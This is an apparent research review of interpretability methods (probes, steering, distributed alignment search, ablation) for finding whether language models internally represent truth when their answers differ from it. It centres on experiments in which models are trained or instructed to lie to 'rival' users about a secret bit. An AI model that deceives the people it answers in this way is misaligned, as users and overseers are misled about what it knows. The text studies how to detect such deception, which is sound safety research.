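In September 2026, Jayabahu compared how two such directions affect a model's answers, a comparison missing from the work on quirky models. The experiments use a game about a secret bit (0 or 1).

The prompt gives the bit and indicates whether the user is an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival its complement. If the bit is 1, for example, it should answer 1 to an ally and 0 to a rival. The model answers with a letter, and the prompt reassigns the letters to 0 and 1 on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

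Jayabahu studied reward-trained models, which learned the game by reinforcement learning, and instructed models, which only had a prompt telling them to lie to rivals. In the evaluation, the reward-trained Gemma-2-9B lied on every rival trial, and the instructed version lied on about four fifths of them.

### Why ally trials cannot identify truth

On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the task prescribes are always the same. A probe that Jayabahu fitted only to these trials could have learned either one, and more ally trials would not have helped. On rival trials the two are always opposite, so fitting on both kinds of trial separates them.

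The two-feature model shows what to expect. Let t be +1 if the bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and let a be +1 or −1 in the same way for the prescribed answer. Suppose the activations are

h = r·t·u + s·a·v

where r and s are the strengths of the two features. On ally trials a = t, so the difference of means is proportional to ru + sv. On rival trials a = −t, and the reading along ru + sv is (r² − s²)t. If the prescribed answer is the stronger feature, the ally-fitted probe gets the bit backwards on every rival trial. With r = 1 and s = 2, for example, the reading is −3t. If half the fitting trials are with allies and half with rivals, a averages out and the difference of means points along u alone.

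Jayabahu fitted logistic-regression probes to the activations just before the model answers and evaluated them by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random trial with bit 1 higher than a random trial with bit 0. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed one gives 0.

At the final layer of the reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. The mixed-fitted probe, which Jayabahu fitted to both kinds of trial, scored 1.000 on the same activations. A score of 0.006 for the true bit is also a score of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, so the ally-fitted probe's output matched the prescribed answer almost every time. Its low score does not by itself show that the model had stopped representing the bit or had hidden it.

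The ally-fitted probe became reversed only partway through the network. In one training run, its score dropped to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and to 0.008 at layer 27. The two-feature model would produce this change if the prescribed answer became the stronger feature at about that depth. Mallen and colleagues saw a similar change in the quirky models, where some probes fitted to Alice's prompts followed the model's output in later layers.

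The comparison between the probes is not perfectly controlled, because the mixed-fitted probe had 700 fitting trials and the ally-fitted probe had about 350. We therefore can't attribute the whole improvement to separating the labels, but the comparison does show that the bit was still linearly readable.

Checking a probe on new ally trials doesn't reveal the problem. In an instructed Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe fitted under one wording of the instruction with a probe fitted under another. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Finding out which probe reads the bit requires rival trials with known bits, and a researcher who has not yet caught a model lying may not have any.

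### Steering with the two directions

Jayabahu then steered the instructed Gemma-2-9B with each direction at layer 32, on 1,000 rival trials. At a dose of 1, the added vector has the same length as the median activation at that layer. A positive dose pushes towards a bit of 1.

Without steering, the model told rivals the truth on 41.9 per cent of the 504 trials where the bit was 1 and on none of the 496 where it was 0, so it leaned towards answering 1. Across all the doses, the share of truthful answers on the bit-1 trials ranged from 16.1 to 92.9 per cent with the ally-fitted direction, but only from 36.5 to 52.4 per cent with the mixed-fitted direction.

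Changing the dose from −0.69 to +0.69 raised the number of truthful answers on these trials from 81 to 432 with the ally-fitted direction, and from 185 to 264 with the mixed-fitted one. Above +0.69, the mixed-fitted direction lost most of its effect, and the truthful share fell back to 0.431 at a dose of 1.37. On the bit-0 trials, the model always lied, except for 57 truthful answers at the ally-fitted direction's largest negative dose.

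An output-based causal test that keeps the direction with the larger effect would choose the ally-fitted one and discard the better truth probe. A test that accepts any clear effect would probably keep both in this model. In the reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, the second test would reject the mixed-fitted direction, which made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at doses up to 1.35, although the ally-fitted direction changed answers at comparable doses.

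The gap narrows or disappears when the pushes are large enough. At layer 24 of the instructed Gemma, at doses of 0.92 and above, a positive push along either direction made the model answer 1 on every rival trial, and a negative push made it answer 0. In a reward-trained Qwen2.5-14B, the ally-fitted direction made all the bit-1 answers truthful at a dose of 1.09, while the mixed-fitted direction still had no effect. The mixed-fitted direction made 56.9 per cent of them truthful at a dose of 2.18, a push more than twice as long as the activation itself.

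Such large pushes are less informative about how the model normally works. When Ahmad and colleagues varied a neuron's signal between its values for a true statement and its false counterpart, later components responded almost linearly. Beyond that range, the response levelled off. Large pushes can also break a model while leaving it with a respectable score. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which covers conflicting instructions, describes a steering setting that scored 0.276 although 98.3 per cent of the outputs were repetition loops. Damage of this kind is hard to notice in a game with one-letter answers.

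### A more ordinary reason for weak steering

The better probe might steer less even if the model had no separate feature for its answer, as with the truthfulness probes that Sadeghi and Becker tested. *How Language Models Choose Sides* reports another gap between probing and steering. At layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, the direction that best separated the two outcomes of an instruction conflict had a steering score of 0.156, compared with 0.530 for an average of four probes for particular conflicts.

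The secret-bit game makes the source of the gap easier to identify because Jayabahu fitted both directions by the same procedure and varied only which trials the fit included. On mixed trials, the prescribed answer varies among trials with the same bit, so a direction fitted to them has to exclude it. A successful player gives the prescribed answer, so it is unsurprising that this direction steers less.

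Unlike Sadeghi and Becker, Jayabahu did not match the side effects of the two directions. The pushes were equal in length relative to the activations, but some of the ally-fitted direction's advantage may come from being more disruptive in general.

### The comparison across five layers

Jayabahu repeated the steering experiment at five depths of the instructed Gemma-2-9B. The cosine in the table is 1 if the two directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

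| Layer | Cosine between the directions | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.996 | Similar for both |
| 16 | 0.986 | Similar for both |
| 24 | 0.773 | Ally-fitted direction stronger |
| 32 | 0.603 | Ally-fitted direction stronger |
| 40 | 0.540 | Almost none for either |

At layers 8 and 16 the two directions are nearly the same, so they could hardly have had different effects. They separate by layer 24, and the ally-fitted direction steers more there and at layer 32. At layer 40 they are further apart than at any other layer in the table, but neither has much effect. The ally-fitted direction never moved the truthful share on bit-1 trials there by more than 0.036 between a negative dose and the matching positive one. A wide angle between the directions therefore does not guarantee a difference in steering.

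The small model predicted that an upstream truth feature would affect answers in early layers but not later ones. The truth feature in this game must be upstream in some form, because a model can't reliably tell rivals the complement of a bit without using the bit. The results loosely fit the prediction. The mixed-fitted direction affects answers as much as the competing direction in early layers, less at layers 24 and 32, and not at all at layer 40.

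The fit is poor in two places. The early layers can't show that truth in particular affects the answer, because the two directions are almost the same there. In the small model, changing the answer feature late should change every answer, but at layer 40 the ally-fitted direction has almost no effect. Jayabahu notes that less computation remains after layer 40 but does not identify the cause.

Steering an upstream truth feature towards 1 should also make the model give a rival the answer 0, because the bit would look like 1 before the model applies the rule for rivals. Steering the answer itself towards 1 should make the model answer 1. At layers 24 and 32, positive pushes along either direction made the answer 1 more common, so by layer 24 even the mixed-fitted direction was acting more like an answer feature than like the input to a lie. One explanation is that the fit did not fully separate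 the two. Another is that the truth feature also pushes the model somewhat directly towards an honest answer, besides helping to compute the lie.

### One push for every trial

Jayabahu cautions that these experiments cannot identify what either direction represents, because every trial in a given condition received the same push. Suppose a push makes the answer 1 ten percentage points more likely on every trial. Truthful answers then become ten points more common when the bit is 1 and ten points less common when it is 0. The result is the same whether the push changed a truth feature that the model uses or biased the model towards one answer.

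On the instructed Gemma's bit-0 trials, the truthful share started at zero and could not fall, which hid half of this pattern. In an earlier experiment with the mixed-fitted direction, Jayabahu also reversed the push on bit-0 trials, but the model still lied on all of them. The bit-1 trials received the same push as before, so they gave no new information.

A more specific intervention would patch only the component along one direction, from an ally trial into a rival trial with the same true bit. Patching a pure truth feature should then change nothing, but patching a pure answer feature should reverse the answer, since the two trials prescribe different answers.

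Jayabahu did patch whole activations from ally trials into rival trials, halfway through the network. In the Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B models that played the game perfectly, this reversed at least 95.5 per cent of the answers. The activations at that point control the answer, but the patch, like the whole-layer patches in the sycophancy studies, doesn't isolate the feature responsible.

### An ablation that did not remove the bit

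When Jayabahu ablated the mixed-fitted direction in the reward-trained Gemma at layer 32, the model still answered allies correctly. On an output-based causal test, this result would be evidence against the truth feature.

As planned, Jayabahu refitted the probe after the ablation, which is the check that Jiang recommends. The new probe still recovered the bit with a score of 1.000. After the ally-fitted direction was removed, a new probe scored 0.968. The model might have answered correctly because it didn't need the bit at that layer, or because the bit was still there.

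Removing more directions was also inconclusive. The table shows a new probe's score after removing one to eight directions. Reversed rankings count as successes, so the lowest possible score is 0.5.

| Layer | 1 direction | 2 directions | 4 directions | 8 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.000 | 0.939 | 0.913 | 0.997 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.591 | 0.608 |

Jayabahu had chosen 0.600 as the highest acceptable score, and two of the results at layer 32 fell just below it. None of the eight results met a stricter limit of about 0.58, the score that probes fitted to randomly shuffled labels reached by chance. The share of correct answers to allies was at least 0.998 in all eight.

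At layer 32, the bit had become hard to read and the model made no errors, which suggests that it had already computed its answer. But a faint remaining signal might be enough for the later layers, and they may also use the bit in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Scoring the answers on ally trials is another problem, because an intact answer feature would be enough to produce a correct reply on those trials.

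Removing a probe direction often leaves the information readable. In Jiang's small networks, removing one direction left a new probe within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 training runs. Even a large drop in task accuracy may not mean the information is gone. In one of Jiang's networks, which tracked how deeply brackets were nested, deleting a single direction cut task accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe still read the depth perfectly.

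*Amnesic Probing* (2020) already used this check for grammatical properties, and reports that after a property was removed, a probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. It also compares each removal with the removal of an equal number of random directions. Meeting this standard can require removing many dimensions. *LEACE* describes a later experiment on parts of speech in which twenty rounds of the same removal method eliminated 360 dimensions and still left the property partly readable. A drop in performance after removing that many dimensions would be hard to attribute to the property.

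### How close the game comes to truth and human belief

The prescribed answer is closer to a deliberate lie than to the human simulator's answer, because the rival in the game has no stated opinion about the bit and the model doesn't have to predict what anyone thinks. The game is still a useful comparison because in both cases two properties agree on one set of questions and differ on another, and the model's answers follow the one that isn't truth.

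The lie in the game is also always the opposite of the truth. A popular misconception need not depend on the true answer, so a model could predict it from what people write without first working out what is true. The game therefore can't test the parallel case, where the argument against the causal test applies in full.

The truth in the game is only a bit given in the prompt. A probe can read it by layer 4, and may be reading a copy of the prompt instead of anything the model worked out. Jayabahu therefore made a version in which the model has to infer the bit. One prompt gives two queue lengths, 74 and 21, and defines the bit as 1 if the first queue is shorter. Other prompts use the opposite rule, so the probe can't rely on which number is larger.

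In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed-fitted probe did no better than chance on these prompts through layer 16, but it scored 1.000 at layer 24 and at the deeper layers Jayabahu sampled. This is good evidence that the probe was not copying a stated answer. However, the model played this version badly, lying on only 54.5 per cent of rival trials and answering allies correctly on 73.3 per cent. Three attempts to use reinforcement learning to train a model to play it failed.

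Steering had much less effect in this version. In Gemma at layer 32, the truthful share on bit-1 trials varied by 0.077 across the range of steering with the ally-fitted direction and by 0.021 with the mixed-fitted direction. Jayabahu's records are inconsistent about whether the steered model was the instructed or the reward-trained one, so the comparison with the original game is uncertain. In an instructed Qwen2.5-14B at layer 40, increasing the dose of the ally-fitted direction from −0.535 to +0.535 raised truthful answers from 52.6 to 68.9 per cent when the bit was 1 and lowered them from 18.6 to 11.4 per cent when it was 0, as a bias towards answering 1 would. The mixed-fitted direction changed either rate by at most 4.1 percentage points from its unsteered level, with no consistent sign.

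The mixed-fitted direction from the original game did not reliably transfer to the version where the bit had to be inferred. In the reward-trained Gemma, its score on that version fell as low as 0.282, although probes fitted to that version reached 1.000 by layer 24. Excluding the prescribed answer had produced an excellent probe for the stated bit, but not a general truth feature.

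## An arithmetic "truth" subspace that encodes the model's own verdict

Jayabahu fitted directions to labelled bits and then measured the effect of steering along them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) combines these two steps. It selects a subspace, the space spanned by one or more directions, by how patching it changes the output. DAS therefore uses the output-based causal test as its search criterion, and it should find whatever scores best on that test.

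### Searching for a subspace by its effect

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS to check whether a network implements a simple algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm, including an intermediate variable such as "this sum is correct", and runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source. DAS then replaces part of the base's activations with the corresponding part of the source's. If the columns of a matrix R are directions of length one at right angles to each other, the patched activations are

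h′ = h(base) + RRᵀ[h(source) − h(base)]

Making the same swap in the algorithm gives the answer the network should now produce. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the network produce that answer as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network produces the algorithm's answer.

A small network from the same paper shows why the choice of directions matters. It computes "p and q" from two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if their values add up to more than 1.8. The base input (0, 1) gives hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94, and the source input (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. Changing p to true in the base should make the answer true, but copying only the first hidden value from the source into the base gives a total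 of 1.54, so the answer stays false. Undoing the rotation, copying the coordinate for p and rotating back gives a total of 1.88, so the answer becomes true.

Even a perfect score doesn't establish what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. They found a subspace that appeared to encode whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", and swapping it had the predicted effect every time. But a second search inside that subspace separated it almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so BERT had stored the words rather than the relation between them. In a smaller network that compared pairs of objects, the same kind of second search did no better than chance, which suggests this network did represent the relation.

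### What the arithmetic subspace contained

*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* applies DAS to three instruction-tuned language models that check arithmetic. DAS found an "arithmetic truth" subspace that could steer wrong verdicts towards right ones, so an output-based causal test would accept it as a truth feature. But on held-out samples, a probe trained to read the correct answer from this subspace performed at chance, while one trained to read the model's own prediction was right every time.

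Together, these scores suggest that the models' verdicts were wrong about as often as they were right. If a model's verdicts had been right 90 per cent of the time, the truth probe could have scored about 90 per cent by copying the verdict, but it scored at chance. If so, truth and verdict were nearly independent, as a comparison between them requires. But models that perform this badly may not have worked out the right answers at all.

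Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, corrected the verdicts. According to the paper, it did this by bypassing the subspace. So the models could do the arithmetic when they wrote out the steps, but when they gave a wrong verdict without writing them out, they may not have computed the right answer.

The result supports only part of the argument against the causal test. The test accepted a subspace that did not encode the correct answer, but the model may have had no truth feature for it to reject.

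### Why the search finds the verdict

A yes-no verdict has only one alternative, so any patch that reverses a wrong verdict makes it right. Suppose a model accepts "38 + 45 = 93". A researcher who knows this is false can patch in the subspace's value from a statement the model rejects, and the model will reject this one too. The researcher already knew the verdict was wrong and chose the source accordingly, so the subspace only had to encode the model's rejection of the source statement.

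The two-feature model leads to the same conclusion when the model's own verdict m replaces the human-belief feature, so that the activations are t·u + m·v and the score is m. On statements the model judges correctly, t and m always agree, but only swaps along v change the answer, as in the parallel case. Training DAS on these statements therefore favours v over u. Adding statements that the model misjudges would not help, because swaps along u would still have no effect. A truth feature could pass only if it were upstream of the verdict, at a layer before the model computes it.

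*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) makes this distinction for models that judge computer programs. It trains DAS only on programs the model judges correctly, and notes that swap success shows whether the subspace "controls the verdict, not how well the verdict predicts correctness". The paper separately uses a probe to test how well the subspace predicts correctness.

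### When correctness and self-judgement conflict

A direction fitted to correct and incorrect answers can track the model's own judgement of those answers, even before anyone intervenes on it. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tests for this by building a set of cases in which a model misjudged its own answer.

Lu sampled eight answers to each question from four instruction-tuned models, kept the questions with both right and wrong answers, and chose one of each at random for every question. In a separate prompt, Lu asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct, and kept a pair only if the model gave at least 70 per cent probability to "yes" or to "no" for both answers. In one example, a model answers 197 to "What is 14 × 14?" and gives an 86 per cent probability that this is correct. The conflict cases are wrong answers that the model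 endorses, like this one, and right answers that it rejects.

Lu took activations from the end of each answer, before the judgement prompt. To get a correctness direction, Lu computed the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers, separately for answers the model endorsed and answers it rejected, and averaged the two results. Lu computed a self-judgement direction the same way, with correctness and endorsement swapped. Lu fitted both directions on mathematics problems and tested them on questions about film actors, then did the reverse. The table gives each direction's AUROC on the conflict cases for the property it is supposed to track, averaged over the middle and later layers.

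| Model | Self-judgement, maths to films | Self-judgement, films to maths | Correctness, maths to films | Correctness, films to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.670 | 0.300 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.572 | 0.222 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.781 | 0.286 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.776 | 0.167 | 0.441 |

Every self-judgement direction did better than chance, and every correctness direction scored below 0.5. As with the ally-fitted probe, a score below 0.5 means the direction tends to follow the opposing property, here self-judgement. The same pattern appeared when Lu tested the directions, without refitting them, on multiple-choice exam questions and TruthfulQA. The two directions in the table also stayed separate after Lu adjusted for the answers' probability and length.

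In the secret-bit game, fitting on both kinds of trial gave a direction that read the bit well. Lu's correctness direction also balances the two properties, but it failed in seven of eight conditions, even on new questions from the same subject, possibly because the features overlap. Suppose correctness has strength 1, self-judgement has strength 3, and the cosine between their directions is 0.5. Along the exact correctness direction, a right answer that the model rejects scores 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5 and a wrong answer that it endorses scores +0.5, so the direction would rank every conflict case backwards.

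Lu studied only questions where a model's answers varied and its judgements were confident, so the results do not show how common such conflicts are. They also cover only information that a linear direction can capture. Lu did not steer or ablate either direction, so we do not know which would pass a causal test.

### An honest mistake or a simulated opinion

Both of these studies compare the correct answer with the model's own verdict, whereas the main argument compares a truth feature with a prediction of what people would say. The difference matters because a truth feature tracks what the model computes to be true, and the model can be wrong. If a model miscalculates and honestly reports the result, its truth feature will match its verdict and not the correct answer. A probe for the correct answer could then fail while a probe for the verdict succeeds, as in the arithmetic study, even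 though the causal test had selected the truth feature.

To rule this out, a researcher would need evidence that the model had computed the right answer when it gave the wrong verdict. A probe that could read the right answer from the rest of the activations would provide some.

The arithmetic result doesn't suggest a simulated person either. Most people would get simple sums right, so a human-belief feature would usually match the correct answer, but the probe could not read the correct answer. Lu's self-judgement direction is harder to interpret because, as Lu notes, it could reflect the model's commitment to an answer as well as its assessment of whether the answer is correct.

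### Patches that open a dormant pathway

An incomplete ablation can hide the influence of a feature that a model uses. Patching can also create an influence that a feature does not normally have. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this illusion with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

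Suppose a researcher patches the direction midway between the first two units from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The units become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have changed the input, but the third unit, which normally carries the input, still has its old value. If the disconnected first unit were a parallel truth feature, the causal test could keep a direction containing that feature even though the model never uses it.

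Searching for the largest effect can lead to a milder form of this mistake. In the model with activations t·u + m·v, when t and m agree, the most effective direction to patch is v tilted 22.5 degrees towards u. Patching along this direction shifts the score by 2.41, compared with 2 for v itself, because the difference in t makes the patch larger.

Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model completes sentences about two people with the name of the one who receives an object. They used DAS to find a direction inside an MLP layer, a component that processes each token separately. Patching this direction reduced the gap between the scores for the right and wrong names by 46.7 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that has no route to the output, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent, and patching the whole layer increased the gap by 8 per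 cent. They also patched a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. This reduced the gap by 140.7 per cent, reversing the model's preference on average. The reduction was still 127.5 per cent after they removed the part that the relevant later components could not read. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream and checking which components write to a direction and read from it.

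Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these effects illusions and regard them as facts about distributed representations. They show that removing the disconnected part of a direction can also discredit the third unit in the small network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the true carrier of the input. Part of that unit's direction lies in the plane that has no effect on the output, and patching only the remainder from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that the patch in GPT-2's MLP layer changed the predicted name only 4.2 per cent of the time, and they consider this a failure to find any relevant structure.

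The calculation is a good reason not to rely on the removal check alone. The low success rate is less decisive, because several components can share a signal that none of them controls alone. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random ones, which is hard to explain as something the layer had learned. Both groups consider overfitting a risk. Wu and colleagues criticise a separate experiment that fitted DAS to a single pair of facts, and recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

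### Activations outside their normal range

Activating a dormant unit can put a network in a state that no ordinary input produces. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common methods also cause departures from a network's ordinary states: patching with a difference of means, sparse autoencoders and DAS.

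In one constructed example, each activation vector has four numbers. Inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). A later unit activates only when the first two numbers add up to more than the last two, which never happens naturally. Adding the class A mean minus the class B mean to the first B vector gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This activates the unit, which by itself changes the classification to A. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the patch had worked.

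Grant and colleagues suggest checking which units an intervention activates, or correcting the patched activations by moving them to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. This correction can also remove a legitimate effect. Adding the same difference to the other B input changes the classification through a unit that class A normally uses. The correction moves both patched activations to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network does not classify as A, so both changes in classification disappear.

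Unusual activations are harmless for many purposes if the difference does not affect later layers, and Grant and colleagues do not claim that the published results they re-examined are wrong. But an intervention that looks harmless on the prompts tested can change the answer on others. They therefore recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing it in varied contexts.

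They also tried adding a penalty to DAS to keep each patched activation close to the average natural activation with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty moved patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy. In small artificial networks, the penalty helped the learned subspace transfer to new classes. They acknowledge having no reliable way to identify which departures from natural activations are harmful.

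A flexible search can also succeed by exploiting chance structure. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could partly control an untrained network once its hidden layer was far larger than its input. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) therefore compares the learned subspace with random subspaces and reports only the learned subspace's margin over a baseline. It also restricts the search to linear subspaces, citing the warning in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that unrestricted mappings can match any network to any algorithm.

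A subspace that encodes the model's verdict could pass all these checks and still be mislabelled as truth. Looking at where swaps fail would be more informative, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes a way to find the inputs on which an interpretation holds. Suppose a model judges 95 per cent of statements correctly and a subspace contains only its verdict. After a swap, the model gives its verdict on the source statement, which is correct 95 per cent of the time. The subspace would therefore score 95 per cent as a representation of truth, and every failure would come from a source statement that the model had misjudged.

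## Separate subspaces for what a model reports and what it infers

A defender of the causal test can reply that a truth feature that doesn't affect the answer would still have detectable effects elsewhere, as Christiano and colleagues' criteria for knowledge suggest. A model that has computed that the diamond is gone should use that result to draw further conclusions, whatever it tells the owner.

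If a model uses the same representation of a fact to report it and to draw inferences from it, a test based on the model's answers will already find that representation, so looking beyond the answers won't help. But if the model uses separate representations, such a test can reject the one it uses for inference.

### A colour and a sorting rule

In one experiment in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Oliver Steele, Jiangtao Wen and Yuxing Han gave models an object's colour and a sorting rule. Blue and green objects went to Anna, and red and brown ones went to Ben. The model then had to state either the colour or the recipient. Qwen2.5-3B always applied the rule correctly.

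The team used DAS to find one subspace that controls the reported colour and another that controls the recipient. They then measured how often swapping each subspace changed each output.

| Model | Subspace trained on | Reported colour changes | Recipient changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Colour | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Recipient | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Falcon3-3B | Colour | 1.00 | 0.49 |
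| Falcon3-3B | Recipient | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Suppose the prompt describes a blue cup and the patch comes from a prompt about a red one. Patching the colour-trained subspace makes Qwen call the cup red, but Qwen still gives it to Anna. Patching the recipient-trained subspace makes Qwen give the cup to Ben, though Qwen usually still calls it blue.

An output-based causal test that used only Qwen's answers about the colour would favour the colour-trained subspace and might well reject the other subspace, even though that one fully controls the conclusion. This could happen if Qwen stores the colour twice, like the honest model with two copies of t, and uses one copy to report the colour and the other to reach the conclusion.

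The separation is much less clean in Falcon, where changing the reported colour also changed about half of the conclusions. The two subspaces still point in mostly different directions in both models, with an average cosine of 0.11 in Qwen and 0.17 in Falcon. A third model, Pythia-2.8b, could not apply the rule. The Qwen figures come from one training run on 240 held-out items, and the experiment used only one sorting rule. The paper reports no random control with these figures. In another of its experiments, random subspaces changed 28 to 38 per cent of answers, so the effects of about 0.3 in the table may be only leakage.

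The recipient-trained subspace also may not contain the colour. DAS selects a subspace for its effect on the recipient, so it might have found the recipient itself, as it found the verdict in the arithmetic study. The paper gives layer 34 of 36 as its usual intervention layer for Qwen, which would leave few layers for applying a rule afterwards. It gives layer 13 of 22 for Falcon, where a change to the colour could still affect the conclusion. This might explain why the separation is cleaner in Qwen, though the models differ in other ways too.

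Changing the rule would distinguish the two possibilities. Suppose the patch comes from a prompt where green objects go to Ben, while in the prompt under test they still go to Anna. If the subspace contains the colour green, the model should answer "Anna", but if it contains the recipient, the model should answer "Ben".

### How far this supports the reply

The experiment partly supports the reply by showing that a subspace with little effect on a report can have a large effect on another output. But each prompt gives the object only one colour, so the report and the conclusion both follow from the same undisputed fact, and no model in the experiment reports what people believe while reasoning from what is true.

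A conclusion the model gives in words is also an answer, so a human simulator can produce it too. If the SmartVault's owner asks whether to file an insurance claim for the diamond, a human simulator will predict what a viewer of the video would conclude and answer no. Asking about consequences would therefore not reveal the truth feature, though the feature's effect on the predicted video still could.

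### A slot for the value and a router for the question

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses prompts that state both a belief and a conflicting reality, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes a sentence about either what Anna thinks or the cup's actual color. The main experiments cover models with 7 and 14 billion parameters from three families.

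They found two parts. The first is a slot, a subspace that stores the colour at the token carrying the relevant value. A slot subspace trained to control answers about belief also controlled answers about reality, and vice versa. In Qwen2.5-14B, the subspace's effect on the other kind of question was 95 per cent as large as its effect on the kind it was trained on. The figure was 89 per cent in Mistral-7B and 87 per cent in OLMo-2-7B, compared with about 3 per cent for random subspaces. When the prompts described materials instead of colours, it was 94 per cent in the Qwen model.

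The other part is a router, a subspace at the end of the question that selects whose version the model gives. To check that the router does not carry a colour, the team patched it from a prompt about a different object in a third colour, such as one where Anna believes a bowl is green. The model then answered "blue", Anna's colour for the cup, to a question it would normally answer with "red". If the patch had carried a colour, the answer would have been "green". This happened in every case, and a patch from a statement about reality switched the answer from "blue" to "red" just as reliably.

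Belief and reality have separate routers. Substituting one for the other produced at most 16 per cent of the effect in the three main models, well under the 30 per cent limit the team had set before testing Mistral and OLMo. The routers also matter without patching. In OLMo-2-7B, ablating the belief router reduced correct answers about belief from 95.6 per cent to zero, and ablating the reality router reduced correct answers about reality from 100 to 2.2 per cent. Random subspaces had almost no effect. One control failed in Qwen, where patching in the belief router sometimes disrupted answers to questions that were already about belief. The team attributes this to activations slightly outside their normal range.

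An output-based causal test could lead a researcher to call the slot a truth feature, because a subspace trained on questions about reality controls the model's answers. The same subspace controls answers about Anna's belief almost as well, so its effect on the answers cannot establish whether it represents reality or her belief. Changing the router does distinguish the two, because it changes whose colour the model reports while leaving both colours in place.

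A model that always answered from the belief router could still mislead the test. Ablating that router would change the model's answers, while ablating the unused reality router should not, so the test would keep the belief router and reject the reality router. Patching in the reality router could then make the model give the true value. However, these models do not always answer from the belief router by default. When asked to complete only "The cup is", they gave the real colour in at least 75 per cent of cases.

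In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the colour word classified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the belief or the reality clause. The subspace controlling the answer did not depend on this information, so the probe result would have been misleading about the slot.

### Paintings, memories and hypothetical cases

The router for belief may not be specific to belief. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* uses examples in which an object has one colour in reality and another in a belief, a painting, the past or a hypothetical case. The team trained an eight-dimensional subspace to select the alternative colour in one kind of context, then applied it unchanged to the others.

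| Model | Success in the same kind of context | Success in other kinds | Transfer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.00 | 0.81–0.85 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 1.00 | 0.79–0.84 | 0.71 |

The transfer index is

(success in other kinds − success of a random subspace) / (success in the same kind − success of a random subspace)

If a random subspace succeeded 38 per cent of the time and the trained one 83 per cent, the index would be 0.45/0.62, or 0.73. The team had decided beforehand to count 0.7 as a shared mechanism. Falcon's average only just reached this, and its three runs ranged from 0.66 to 0.74. In all three models, subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the others.

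So a subspace that seems to select human belief might select any version of events that differs from the real one. Similarly, the signal that Sahin and colleagues found for outdated beliefs also responded to outdated photographs.

The method for finding the router also matters. In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping along the difference of means between the two contexts produced the alternative colour in 58.3 per cent of cases, the same rate as a random direction. A single direction learned by DAS succeeded in 88.3 per cent of cases, and a four-dimensional subspace succeeded in all of them. A researcher who tried only the difference of means would have wrongly concluded that nothing at this location selects between the two.

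### Looking back to a stored value

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* describes how a model can fetch a value only when a question requires it. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. According to the paper, the model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind, and stores the marks for all three at the word for the drink. When asked about Carla and the cup, the model finds the mark for the second drink and uses it to look back in the story and retrieve "coffee".

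An experiment on Llama-3-70B-Instruct separated these steps. The original story mentioned beer first, and the correct answer was "coffee". The researchers replaced the last token's activations with those from another story, where tea came first and was the correct answer. Patching after layer 56 changed the model's answer to "tea", as one would expect if the model had already retrieved the drink. Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which was the correct answer in neither story. The patch had carried over the mark for the first drink, and the model used it to look up the first drink in the original story.

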